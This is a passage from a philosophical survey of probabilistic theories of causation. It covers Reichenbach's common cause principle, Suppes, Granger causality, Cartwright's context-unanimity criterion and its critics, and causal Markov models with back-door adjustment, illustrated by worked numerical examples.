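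Admitting every observable event would not be enough, as an example from Arntzenius shows. Cleopatra puts one molecule of poison, enough to kill, into each of a hundred goblets of wine, lets the molecules drift about, and has a hundred slaves drink half a goblet each. If a slave swallows the molecule, both hands turn red and death follows. Suppes's definition requires a cause to precede its effect, so suppose that the left hand turns red slightly before the right. A red left hand then raises the probability of a red right hand from about one half to 1. The earlier event that screens off one from the other is the molecule's being in the half that the slave drank, which nobody can observe. Relative to observable events, the red left hand is therefore a genuine cause of the red right hand. Arntzenius concluded that the common cause principle cannot hold for any class of events that has causes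 outside the class.

Leaving out a factor can also conceal a real cause. Suppes classified only prima facie causes, so his definitions leave out any cause that does not raise the probability of its effect overall. Smoking is such a cause in a population where just enough smokers exercise to hide the harm. In Spohn's example, a neurosis lasts equally long on average with and without psychoanalysis, although the treatment speeds up recovery among poor patients and slows it among rich ones.

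The verdict can therefore change repeatedly as investigators consider more factors. Suppes saw no natural end to the process. He pointed out that after dividing the Berkeley applicants by department, one could look separately at the borderline cases and perhaps find a bias there. Spohn argued that the changes are logically certain to stop only when the whole past is included. He therefore defined a direct cause as an event that raises the probability of a later event, given everything else that happened before the later event.

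This definition handles the barometer, the smokers and Cleopatra's slaves, provided "everything" is taken literally. But Spohn made it relative to a fixed probability space, meaning a collection of events together with their probabilities, so the problem of choosing concepts becomes the problem of choosing a space. A small space may leave out the pressure, while a space containing every complete state of a deterministic world would again have no causes in it.

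### A screening-off variable almost always exists

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, showed when an unrestricted search for a hidden common cause of finitely many two-valued variables can succeed. They proved that a further variable λ, conditional on which all the variables are independent, exists if and only if the variables have a joint distribution, meaning a single assignment of probabilities to every combination of their values.

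If λ exists, averaging over its values gives the probability of every combination of the variables' values, and these probabilities are a joint distribution. Conversely, Suppes and Zanotti construct λ from a joint distribution. With n two-valued variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and λ takes a different value for each. Each value of λ therefore fixes every variable, so the variables are uncorrelated given λ.

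For the barometer, λ has four values, one for each combination of mercury and storm. In the invented numbers, the mercury drops and a storm follows on 12.8 per cent of days, only the mercury drops on 9.2 per cent, only a storm comes on 5.2 per cent, and neither happens on 72.8 per cent. This λ screens off the mercury from the storm perfectly, but it only records which of the four outcomes occurred and has nothing to do with air pressure. Suppes and Zanotti wrote that its artificial character "severely limits its scientific interest".

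Some sets of correlations have no joint distribution. Three coins, for example, cannot all land opposite to one another. Suppes and Zanotti show that for three variables that are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, the three pairwise correlations must add up to at least −1. Three correlations of −0.5 violate this, so they could appear only if investigators measured each pair in a separate experiment. Measurements on quantum particles can similarly lack a joint distribution. But when researchers record all their variables for the same cases, the variables always have a joint distribution, so a suitable λ always exists.

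Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, explained what this implies for mental tests. Psychologists use a hidden ability, or "latent trait", to explain why people who answer one question correctly tend to answer others correctly. Among people with the same level of the trait, the answers are independent. If the trait is unrestricted, one can be found for any set of answers, so a theory of ability is testable only if psychologists add restrictions. For example, if there is a single trait, and more of it never makes a correct answer less likely, then the answers must be positively associated, which data can contradict.

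### Adding the missing common cause

Reichenbach's principle requires an event that is either present or absent, but λ usually has more than two values. In *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (2008) close this gap with a stronger result. They prove that any classical probability space, meaning one that follows the ordinary rules of probability, can be enlarged to contain events that meet all four of Reichenbach's conditions for any finite set of its correlations.

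They make two copies of every possible outcome and divide the outcome's probability between the copies. Being in the first copy is then a new event, and the old events keep their old probabilities. They choose the shares so that the new event satisfies the four conditions for one correlation, then repeat the procedure for the next. They rule out the trivial solution in which C is A itself. Even so, P(A | C) and P(B | C) can take any values within certain limits, so infinitely many different hidden common causes fit the same correlation.

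Burešová (2025), in *A Countable Boolean Algebra That Is Reichenbach's Common Cause Complete*, gives a formula for a particularly simple one. Take any event C that occurs only when A and B both occur and has probability

P(C) = [P(A & B) − P(A) × P(B)] / [1 + P(A & B) − P(A) − P(B)].

For the theatre troupe this is 0.0441/0.733, or about 0.06. Over 1,000 performances the two actors are both ill on 73 nights, so we can mark any 60 of those nights. Both actors are ill on every marked night. On the other 940 nights, each is ill on 110 and both are ill on 13, the number expected if their illnesses were independent. The marks therefore satisfy all four conditions. The actual cause was bad food. It was served on 100 nights, and at least one actor was well on 36 of them.

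Burešová also notes that no finite collection of events with positive correlations contains common causes for all of them, though some infinite collections do. A researcher with a finite list of variables will therefore have to look outside the list for some of the common causes that the principle requires.

Hofer-Szabó and colleagues conclude that correlated events in a classical space that lacks a common cause for them do not refute the principle, because such a space is merely incomplete. If the principle claims only that some screening-off event exists, ordinary correlations can neither falsify nor support it. The serious counterexamples rely on further requirements, such as that one common cause should account for several correlations. The principle has more content if C must be a real cause, but as the example of Brown's early bus showed, the four conditions do not distinguish a real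 cause from a stand-in.

The same results also undermine the unrestricted definition of a cause. The mathematics doesn't fix when the added event occurs, so we can place it before the supposed cause, where it screens off smoking from cancer just as it screens off barometer readings from storms. The freedom to add events thus protects Reichenbach's principle but leaves nothing that meets his definition of a cause. If we restrict which events can screen off a cause, genuine causes meet the definition again, but so does anything correlated with an effect only through a common cause that the restriction excludes.

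### Granger's definition

The economist Clive Granger proposed a definition of causation for time series, which are variables recorded at regular intervals. In the version from 1980 that Spohn quotes, Ωₙ stands for "all the knowledge in the universe" available at time n. Ωₙ − Xₙ stands for the same knowledge without the values of X up to that time. With the letters changed so that X is the candidate cause, X causes Y if, for some set of values S,

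P(Yₙ₊₁ is in S | Ωₙ) ≠ P(Yₙ₊₁ is in S | Ωₙ − Xₙ).

For Granger, X causes Y if the history of X improves a prediction of the next value of Y that already uses everything else. Spohn found this definition very close to his own. The main differences are that Granger counted any change in the probabilities, not only an increase, and considered only effects at the next step.

The appeal to all knowledge rules out hidden common causes by stipulation, since Ω already includes them. Taken literally, it also rules out real causes. If a newspaper prints the value of X every day, removing X from Ω removes no information, so by this definition X causes nothing.

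In practice, economists replace Ω with the variables they have. Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, describes the usual test. The researcher predicts Y from its own past, then from the pasts of both X and Y, and checks whether the second prediction has significantly smaller errors. If it does, X "Granger-causes" Y. A multivariate test also includes the past of any other measured variables in both predictions.

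If a hidden common cause reaches X one step before Y, X will pass this test as a cause of Y. Suppose that storms far out at sea send swell to an island, where it arrives after one day, and by a separate route to a coastal town, where it arrives after two. A storm occurs on half of all days, independently of other days. Each place has heavy swell with probability 0.9 if there was a storm the right number of days earlier and 0.1 if there wasn't. Given only the town's own record, its swell tomorrow is heavy with probability 0.5. Heavy swell at the island today raises this probability to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while a calm day there lowers it to 0.18. The town's record doesn't help to predict the island's swell. The test would thus find a strong influence from the island to the town and none in the other direction, though a breakwater around the island would not change the swell at the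 town. If the researcher also had a record of the storms, the island's swell would no longer improve the prediction, because the town's probability of heavy swell would be 0.9 two days after a storm and 0.1 otherwise, whatever the swell at the island.

Adedayo tries to give the test a causal meaning by requiring that X and Y be dependent when considered alone and remain dependent given the past of the other variables. The first requirement removes false links that appear only because the researcher held a collider fixed, and the second removes those due to common causes that the researcher has measured. But Adedayo assumes that the other variables stand for everything else in the world, and without that assumption the island meets both requirements. The first requirement can also reject real causes, such as smoking in the population where exercise exactly hides the harm.

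## Cartwright, Skyrms and Eells: hold every other cause fixed

Whether an earlier event screens off a cause depends on which events we consider, and neither Reichenbach nor Suppes found a natural way to restrict them. Cartwright used causation itself to restrict them. To judge whether C causes E, she held fixed the other causes of E and nothing else.

### Principle CC

According to her principle, which she labelled CC, C causes E if and only if

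P(E | C & K) > P(E | K) for every K.

Each K is a background context, which Cartwright called a "test situation". It records, for every factor in a certain set, whether that factor is present or absent, so n factors give 2ⁿ contexts. Four conditions determine the set:

1. Every factor in the set either causes E or prevents it.
2. C is not in the set.
3. Every other factor that causes or prevents E is in the set, unless condition 4 excludes it.
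4. C does not cause any factor in the set.

The other causes are held fixed because a factor that doesn't vary can't be correlated with anything. If everyone in a group exercises, the smokers in it can't be more likely to exercise than the non-smokers.

Air pressure, for example, causes storms, and a falling barometer doesn't change it, so we hold it fixed when testing whether the barometer's fall causes a storm. Pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, so once pressure is fixed, the barometer's fall doesn't change the probability of a storm and doesn't count as a cause.

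The same reasoning works for any common cause U of C and E. Condition 3 puts U in the set because U causes E, and condition 4 doesn't remove it because C doesn't cause U. Within each context, U is either always present or always absent, so the factor P(U)(1 − P(U)) in the covariance identity is zero and U can't make C and E dependent.

Condition 3 covers all the causes of E, including any that investigators don't know about. So in the example population, the habit doesn't cause the illness even if nobody has ever heard of the trait U. Under Suppes's definition, it did count as a cause relative to a set of concepts that left the trait out. But an investigator who doesn't know about the trait can't work out what CC implies.

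Under CC, a cause can also lower the overall probability of its effect. In Cartwright's example, smokers have less heart disease than non-smokers because they exercise more. Exercise prevents heart disease, so it must be held fixed. Smoking then raises the risk both among people who exercise and among those who don't, so it counts as a cause.

Salmon gave a different counterexample to the idea that causes raise the probability of their effects, and Cartwright answered it in the same way. Someone picks at random either a piece of polonium or a piece of uranium and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The polonium produces a large number of clicks with probability 0.9 and the uranium with probability 0.1, so the overall probability is 0.5. Drawing the uranium lowers the probability to 0.1, although the uranium causes the clicks when they occur. Cartwright pointed out that the uranium is present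 only when the more powerful polonium is absent. If we hold the polonium fixed as absent, uranium raises the probability. But one of the two pieces is always drawn, so the experiment gives no frequency of clicks without either. Cartwright's contexts are hypothetical populations, and sometimes the probabilities in them have to come from elsewhere, here from physics.

Condition 4 leaves out the steps by which C brings about E, such as the tar that smoking deposits in the lungs, for the same reason that Reichenbach left out events later than C. Cartwright admitted that the condition excludes too much, since it also drops a factor that C sometimes causes, even in cases where something else caused it. If smoking leaves some people too breathless to exercise, exercise drops out of the set of factors held fixed, even for people whose jobs keep them active. In this case the job stays in the set,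 because it affects heart disease through exercise, and holding it fixed prevents the confounding.

*Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* explains that Cartwright revised the condition in a 1989 book. The revised condition assigns anyone whom C has altered to the context they would have been in without C. Applying it requires knowing why each particular person doesn't exercise, as well as which factors cause heart disease in general.

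### Causation on both sides

Three of the four conditions use the word "cause", so CC can't define causation in terms of probability. Cartwright accepted this but argued that CC still restricts which causal claims can be true together, given the probabilities.

In the example population, the trait U raises the probability of illness from 0.1 to 0.5 both among people with the habit and among people without it. U therefore passes the test whether or not we hold the habit fixed, so it must be a cause of the illness. If the habit doesn't cause U, we hold U fixed and the habit fails the test. If the habit does cause U, condition 4 excludes U from the factors we hold fixed. The habit then raises the probability of illness from 0.18 to 0.42, so it causes the illness by way of U. CC thus rules out the claim that the habit causes the illness and U does not, but it leaves open whether U is a common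 cause of the habit and the illness or a link in a chain from one to the other. Cartwright concluded that two worlds could have the same probabilities and different causal laws.

She also hoped that CC would distinguish causes from effects without mentioning time, because the other causes of E are not the same as the other causes of C. This doesn't always work. In the example population, 83 per cent of ill people have U, compared with 36 per cent of healthy people, and holding the habit fixed doesn't remove the difference. If U has no other causes, the illness therefore passes the test as a cause of U, an inherited trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses arguments by Wayne Davis and Ellery Eells that CC sometimes counts effects as causes of their own causes. Eells, who developed Cartwright's theory furthest, required causes to come before their effects.

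Other philosophers have since tried to restore the reduction of causation to probability by letting the set of variables grow indefinitely, as Papineau describes.

### Departments and roller skates

Cartwright used the Berkeley admissions data to explain why it would be a mistake to hold everything fixed, even though leaving out a cause can give wrong answers.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, analysed 12,763 applications to Berkeley for autumn 1973. Berkeley would have admitted about 1,771 women if men and women had been equally likely to get in, but it admitted 1,494. (Cartwright's paper accidentally gives men the higher rejection rate.) When Bickel and colleagues tested 85 departments separately, however, they found significant bias against women in only four, and against men in six.

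The explanation is that women tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English but only 2 per cent in mechanical engineering, and departments that required more mathematics were generally easier to enter. In a hypothetical example from Bickel and colleagues, one department admits half of its 400 male and 200 female applicants, and another admits a third of its 150 male and 450 female applicants. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, but together they admit about 45 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women.

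To correct for this at Berkeley, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's admission rate by its number of female applicants and added up the results. This gave an expected total of about 1,433 women, 60 fewer than Berkeley admitted.

Cartwright wrote that if the gap had also disappeared when applicants were divided by roller-skating ability, this would be no defence against the charge of discrimination. Applying to an overcrowded department is the kind of thing that causes rejection, but skating ability is not. If every way of dividing a population counted, almost any true causal claim would fail because of some irrelevant factor with the right correlations. CC also rules out the list of birth instants that could make any cause spurious on Suppes's definition, since being born at a listed instant doesn't cause cholera.

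Cartwright argued that correlations with causally irrelevant factors can persist over time and across random samples, in which case statistical tests won't identify them as accidents. She was answering the objection that an irrelevant factor can't really change the probabilities, so any such correlation must be an accident of the sample. Brown's early bus, for example, reliably screens off his secretary's coffee from his visitor without causing either.

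Department is an awkward example for Cartwright, though, because it probably lies on a path from an applicant's sex to admission. Bickel and colleagues thought that women's upbringing and education steered them towards crowded fields. If so, condition 4 rules out holding department fixed, and CC implies that being a woman caused rejection at Berkeley through the departments women applied to. To isolate the committees' decisions, we have to hold department fixed despite condition 4, which leads to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* calls path-specific causation.

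Department is not the only other cause of admission, either. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women who applied in any given field were equally well qualified, because this would have been very difficult to check. If the women were better qualified, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination against them.

### Effective strategies

Decision theorists commonly measured how well a strategy S serves a goal G by the conditional probability P(G | S). By this measure, buying a TIAA policy would be a good way to live longer. Cartwright proposed that S is an effective strategy for G if and only if

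Σ P(G | S & K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K).

Each sum runs over the contexts K that are still possible when the person decides. The contexts are made up of the causes of G other than S. The right-hand side is the current probability of G, and the left-hand side is meant to be its probability if the person adopts S and the mix of contexts stays the same.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people live healthily, as do 80 per cent of policyholders. Suppose also that, with or without a policy, 70 per cent of people who live healthily reach the age of 85, and 40 per cent of everyone else does. The probability that a policyholder reaches 85 is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the whole population. In Cartwright's formula, the left-hand side is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52, which equals the right-hand side, so buying a policy is useless for reaching 85.

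The formula differs from the conditional probability only in its weights. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(G | S) = Σ P(G | S & K) × P(K | S).

Cartwright's formula has P(K) where this has P(K | S). If S is independent of the contexts, then P(K | S) = P(K) for every K, and her formula gives P(G | S). This independence is a no-confounding condition, since it means that people who adopt S have the same mix of other causes as everyone else. With two contexts, the gap between P(G | S) and the formula is

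[P(G | S & K₁) − P(G | S & K₂)] × [P(K₁ | S) − P(K₁)],

which in the insurance example is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. It vanishes only if S is independent of the contexts or they make no difference to G among people who adopt S. With three or more contexts, the errors may also happen to cancel, so the two measures can agree even when S and the contexts are dependent.

The formula is also a sensible guide to whether to smoke. For someone who doesn't yet know whether they will exercise, the risk of heart disease is 0.35 as things stand and 0.40 if they smoke.

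Dividing the population by different factors can give different answers, so the formula is useful only to someone who knows which factors are causes. Cartwright thought that whether a strategy works is an objective fact. She concluded that there must also be objective causal laws to determine the right division.

Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, called this argument "badly flawed". She still believed in causal laws and considered CC a good test of whether one thing causes another. But introducing a cause usually changes other things too. When California cut class sizes across the state to improve reading scores, it needed far more teachers and classrooms. Poor teachers and poor facilities offset the benefit of small classes, and scores didn't improve as hoped. Small classes may well have helped in every context, and the policy could have fallen short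 without a hidden common cause misleading anyone about their effect. The policy changed how common the contexts were, so the old weights no longer applied.

### Suppes's doubt

CC and the strategy formula both refer to every other cause of the effect. In 1984 Suppes was sceptical that "we can know when situations are causally homogeneous", meaning alike in all those causes. His example was a study of 8,278 Norwegian men, in which 14 of the 19 lung cancers under study occurred among the 2,642 men who consumed little vitamin A. To apply CC, researchers would have to divide the men by smoking, heredity and everything else that affects lung cancer. Just five yes-or-no factors would make 32 contexts, and at least 13 of them would contain none of the 19 cancers.

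Cartwright can answer that CC states what has to be true if C causes E, and that this may be true even if nobody can check it. In passages from her 1989 book that the *Remarks* quote, she adds that investigators needn't know all the other causes of an effect to identify one. For example, if a coin toss decides who receives a treatment, the treatment is independent of every context, known or unknown. The conditional probability then equals Cartwright's sum, although nobody has listed the contexts. The complete set of causes is still needed to explain why the method works.

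Papineau also points out that researchers working without randomization have to consider only common causes, not all causes. A cause of lung cancer unconnected with vitamin A is equally common among men who consume a lot of vitamin A and men who consume little, so leaving it out doesn't bias the comparison. This leaves far fewer causes to measure, but the Norwegian researchers would still need a reason to believe that they had measured all the common causes, and CC doesn't provide one.

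Suppes also doubted that causal homogeneity is a well-defined notion, since researchers can always divide their data further. Twardy and Korb (2004), in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, distinguish two meanings. A population is objectively homogeneous for an effect if no property computable beforehand changes the effect's probability. It is epistemically homogeneous if we know of no such property. Suppes's practical worry is about knowing whether a population is objectively homogeneous, so it doesn't show that the notion is unclear. The word "beforehand" excludes properties constructed from the results, such as the list of birth instants.

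A clear definition of objectively homogeneous populations doesn't guarantee that they exist, and the philosopher John Dupré saw no reason to assume that they do. In *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells* (1990), he pointed out that 31 factors would produce 2³¹ contexts, or about two billion, roughly the scale of the human population. Many contexts would be empty and others would contain only one or two people, so frequencies couldn't show whether smoking raises the risk of heart attacks in each of them.

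### Must a cause work in every context?

CC requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context. Philosophers call this requirement contextual unanimity. Cartwright exempted contexts in which the effect is certain to happen anyway, but the requirement is still very strict. Striking a match doesn't raise the probability of a flame where there is no oxygen, so under CC striking matches would not cause flames.

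Cartwright dealt with such cases by describing the cause more precisely. An acid poison can kill and so can an alkali poison, but a person who swallows both may survive. She counted three causal truths: acid without alkali causes death, alkali without acid causes death, and the two together do not. Similarly, striking a match in the presence of oxygen causes a flame. Brian Skyrms instead weakened the requirement, so that a cause has to raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none. By this standard, striking matches causes flames.

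Dupré raised a harder case, in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from 0.01 to 0.12 for almost everyone but lowers it from 0.01 to 0.005 for the 1 per cent of people who carry a certain gene. Neither Cartwright's rule nor Skyrms's would then count smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because it lowers the probability of cancer in one context. Researchers can hardly rule out that some such gene exists, so on these rules they would have no good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer.

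He proposed that C causes E if C raises the probability of E in a "fair sample", one with the same mix of other causes as the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this as

Σ P(E | C & K) × P(K) > Σ P(E | not-C & K) × P(K).

The left-hand side has the same form as Cartwright's strategy formula. For smoking, it is 0.99 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.119, and the right-hand side is 0.01. Smoking therefore causes lung cancer despite the gene. Randomised trials estimate this difference between averages.

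Eells kept the requirement of unanimity but added categories. C is a positive cause of E if it raises the probability in every context, a negative cause if it lowers it in every context, neutral if it makes no difference in any, and otherwise mixed. In this example, smoking is a mixed cause of lung cancer in the whole population, a positive cause among people without the gene and a negative cause among people with it. The four rules compare as follows, where the first column of verdicts supposes that the gene merely makes smoking harmless:

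| Rule | Gene makes smoking harmless | Gene makes smoking protective |
|---|---|---|
| Cartwright | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Skyrms | Cause | Not a cause |
| Eells | Mixed cause | Mixed cause |
| Dupré | Cause | Cause |

Dupré objected that, on Eells's view, nobody could say in which population smoking is a positive cause of cancer until they had identified every relevant factor. Eells objected that Dupré's average depends on who is in the population. If smoking prevented heart attacks among people who exercise and caused them among the rest, Dupré's verdict would change with the number of people who exercise. Dupré accepted this and saw nothing odd in it, since our habits can affect how smoking acts on us just as our biochemistry can. Twardy and Korb object that unanimity ignores the size of an effect, because a treatment that improves survival by 300 per cent in one group of patients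 and by 5 per cent in another counts the same as one that helps both groups equally.

Much of this dispute concerns only the word "cause". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everyone involved can agree on how smoking affects people with and without the gene and still disagree about whether to call it a cause. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, starts from the facts about which factors are causally relevant to which, then uses probabilities to sort the relevant ones into positive, negative and mixed causes.

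The choice of rule makes no difference in the case of a simple hidden common cause. In the example population, if we hold the trait U fixed, the habit has no effect in either context, so it is not a cause under Cartwright's, Skyrms's or Dupré's rule and is neutral under Eells's. If we leave U out, the habit raises the probability of illness in the only context that remains, so it is a cause under all four rules.

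It does matter which factors go into the contexts. Suppose that U makes people more likely to take up the harmless habit, as before, but raises the risk of illness from 0.3 to 0.9 among carriers of some gene and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 among everyone else. By the standard of unanimity, U neither causes nor prevents the illness, so a strict reading of condition 1 leaves it out. If we hold only the gene fixed, the habit raises the probability of illness from 0.42 to 0.78 among carriers and lowers it from 0.26 to 0.14 among the rest. The habit therefore looks like a mixed cause, although it has no effect on the illness. Cartwright could avoid this by treating U with the gene and U without it as separate factors. On Eells's theory, we hold fixed every factor causally relevant to the effect, including mixed causes, so U is already included.

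Under unanimity, hidden causes can matter even when they are not common causes. Dupré's gene is unrelated to who smokes, so it creates no spurious dependence, and a randomised trial would estimate the average effect correctly even if nobody knew about the gene. Yet by CC, smoking would not cause lung cancer if the gene existed. Dupré's average can be wrong only if the groups compared have different mixes of other causes. Where researchers can't assign people at random, he recommends choosing samples of smokers and non-smokers in which the other known causes are as common as in the whole population. He concedes that overlooking a factor may still lead to the wrong result.

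## The assumption in causal models: nothing left out that drives two variables

Cartwright's contexts include every other cause of the effect, and nobody can list them all. The causal models that have largely replaced theories like hers let an investigator leave out any number of causes, provided that no omitted cause drives two of the variables in the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions that have most interested philosophers come from Judea Pearl and from the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines.

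### The causal Markov condition and causal sufficiency

A model of this kind consists of a set of variables, a causal graph without loops, and a probability distribution over the variables. The causal Markov condition connects the graph to the distribution. For every variable X in the set,

P(X | direct causes of X & N) = P(X | direct causes of X),

where N is any selection of the variables that X does not cause. For anyone who knows the direct causes of X, only effects of X can carry further information about it.

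It follows that the probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. This can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. Six yes-or-no variables have 64 combinations, so a full description takes 63 probabilities. If the six form a chain, 11 are enough, one for the first variable and two for each of the others.

The causal Markov condition fails for many sets of variables. A correct graph of only a barometer's reading and a storm has no arrows, since neither causes the other, so the condition implies that they are independent. They are in fact strongly dependent, because air pressure, which the set omits, affects both. We can expect the condition to hold only if the set is causally sufficient, meaning that no omitted variable would be a direct cause of two members if we added it. A causally sufficient set can still omit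 more distant common causes. For example, if grandparents' income affects a child's schooling and exam results only through the parents' income, a set that includes the parents' income can leave out the grandparents'.

Only omitted common causes threaten a model's causal claims. In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau (2022) points out that adding a variable never changes the correlations among the variables already there. The new variable can at most screen off some of them. If such a variable lies between a cause and its effect, the original causal claim still holds, with an extra step in the middle. If it is a common cause, the claim was false. In his example, researchers find that parents' income is correlated with the type of school a child attends and conclude that it influences the choice of school. Their data would look the same if grandparents' income influenced both and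 parents' income had no effect on schooling.

### A hidden cause in a chain

A hidden common cause can also make the condition fail for a graph whose arrows are all correct. Suppose taking a course (X) helps people pass an exam (Y), and passing helps them get a job (Z), so the graph is X → Y → Z. Y is the only direct cause of Z in this graph, so the condition implies that among people who passed, those who took the course are no more likely to get the job than those who did not.

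Now suppose that ambition, which nobody has measured, leads people to take the course and also impresses employers. Half of the population is ambitious. Of the ambitious, 80 per cent take the course, against 20 per cent of the others. People who take the course pass with probability 0.9 and people who don't with probability 0.1, whether or not they are ambitious. The probability of getting the job is 0.1, plus 0.4 for passing and 0.4 for being ambitious. Among people who passed, those who took the course get the job with probability

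0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82,

and those who didn't take it with probability 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58. The course still predicts the job once the exam result is known, because it is evidence of ambition.

If we add ambition to the graph, Z has two direct causes, and given both of them the course makes no difference to Z. An investigator who can't measure ambition can still draw a double-headed arrow, X ↔ Z, to represent a hidden common cause. Under the usual convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, an investigator who leaves out such an arrow asserts that the two variables have no hidden common cause.

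A graph with double-headed arrows still implies some independences. By another form of the causal Markov condition, two variables are independent given any set of variables that blocks every path between them. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. Here Y blocks the path X → Y → Z but not the path X ↔ Z, so the graph no longer implies that X and Z are independent given Y.

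### Independent errors

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the causal Markov condition holds whenever two assumptions do. The first is that each variable is a function of its direct causes in the set and an error term, which stands for every other influence on it:

X = f(direct causes of X, error of X).

The second is that the errors are independent of one another. The functions can have any form, and the errors any distribution.

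This holds because the error of X affects only X and the effects of X. All the other variables, including the direct causes of X, get their values from other errors, so they are independent of the error of X. Once we fix the direct causes, only that error can make X vary, so X is independent of the rest of these variables.

Independent errors are roughly the same thing as an absence of hidden common causes. If the model leaves out air pressure, pressure is part of the error for both the mercury and the storm, so the two errors are dependent. Conversely, suppose the variables are causally sufficient. Then nothing causes the errors of both X and Y, and the error of X does not cause the error of Y, because in either case there would be an omitted cause of both X and Y. The two errors are therefore causally unrelated.

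But to conclude that the errors are independent, we have to assume that causally unrelated things are never correlated, which is Reichenbach's common cause principle. The principle follows from the causal Markov condition. With nothing held fixed, only a collider can block a path, so if two variables are dependent, some path between them has no collider. Such a path either runs along the arrows from one variable to the other or leads back to a common cause of both. But the theorem gives us the condition only if the errors are independent, so using it to prove the principle would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the condition can't justify the principle, because both rest on similar assumptions about causation and probability.

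Pearl uses the term "Causal Markov Condition" differently from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. For Pearl, it is the theorem. He believes that systems above the microscopic scale are deterministic, although we never know all the factors that affect them. As we add variables to a model, the factors still missing may become independent of one another, and the condition then holds. He takes a failure of the condition to mean that we have not added enough variables.

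Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables. They argue that a great many systems satisfy it and that scientists already rely on it, for instance in randomised trials. When a coin decides who gets a drug, nothing else causes treatment, so the condition implies that treatment and recovery are independent unless treatment affects recovery. Without such an assumption, a higher recovery rate among treated patients would not show that the drug works. This is a good argument, but it supports only the special case in which a variable shares no causes with anything else. Cartwright, among others, denies that the condition holds in general for indeterministic systems.

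An investigator with a particular data set faces the same question on either reading. Pearl's requires knowing whether the errors are independent, and the other requires knowing whether the variables are well chosen and causally sufficient, but neither provides a way to find out.

### Exchangeability

Statisticians and epidemiologists often state the assumption without a graph. They write Yₓ for the outcome a person would have if X were set to x. Each person has several such outcomes, and the one that we observe is the one for the value of X that the person actually received. Exchangeability given L, where L is a set of measured factors, means that

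Yₓ is independent of X given L, for every value x.

Among people with the same L, those who received x and those who didn't would have had the same average outcome if all of them had received x.

The example population shows how this can fail. The habit has no effect on anyone there, so the 500 people with the habit would fall ill at a rate of 0.42 even if they gave it up, compared with 0.18 for the other 500. The two groups are therefore not exchangeable. Among people with the trait U, however, the rate would be 0.5 in both groups, and among people without it 0.1, so the groups are exchangeable given U.

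A researcher who hasn't measured U can't test whether the groups are exchangeable. Suppose that in a second population the trait is absent, the groups are exchangeable, and the habit itself raises the rate of illness from 0.18 to 0.42.

| | Trait to blame | Habit to blame |
|---|---|---|
| People with the habit: observed rate | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| The same people, had they not had it | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| People without the habit: observed rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
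| The same people, had they had it | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The two populations differ only in the second and fourth rows, which describe things that never happened. No sample, however large, contains the same person both with and without the habit. Measuring more factors doesn't remove the difficulty, because any difference that remains among people who are alike in all of them has the same two possible explanations. To test exchangeability, researchers must make a further assumption about causes.

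### Back-door paths and the adjustment formula

We can use a causal graph to determine which factors would make the groups exchangeable. A back-door path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as habit ← trait → illness in the example population. Such paths can create a dependence between X and Y that doesn't come from the effect of X. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that L contain no effects of X and block every back-door path from X to Y. If L meets both conditions, the groups are exchangeable given L.

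This is less demanding than causal sufficiency. In the case of the smokers who exercise, a job that encourages both habits creates the back-door path smoking ← job → exercise → heart disease. Smoking, exercise and heart disease are not a causally sufficient set, because the set omits the job, which directly causes two of them. But controlling for exercise blocks the path, so a researcher who doesn't know about the job can still work out the effect of smoking.

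The calculation uses the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x & L = l) × P(L = l),

where the sum runs over the values of L. It takes three steps to derive. The probability of Yₓ in the whole population is the average of its probabilities at each value of L, weighted by how common each value is. By exchangeability, the probability at a given value of L is the same among the people who actually received x. And for those people Yₓ is the outcome that we observe. The formula needs some people with X = x at every value of L, because otherwise there is no observed rate to put into the sum.

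In the example population, L is the trait, which half of the town has. The formula gives an illness rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 whether everyone has the habit or nobody does, so it correctly implies that the habit is harmless.

Cartwright's formula for strategies and Dupré's rule have the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, but they sum over contexts made up of all the other causes. The adjustment formula sums only over variables that block the back-door paths, and one variable may be enough.

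Ordinary choices are not interventions, so people deciding what to do also need the formula. In an example from Papineau, a family's wealth affects both whether the parents choose an expensive school and how well the child does in exams. The gap in results between expensive and cheap schools is therefore larger than the school's effect on the child. Parents who know how wealthy they are should compare children from similarly wealthy families, and those who don't know which group they belong to should use the weighted average.

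### When measuring more makes things worse

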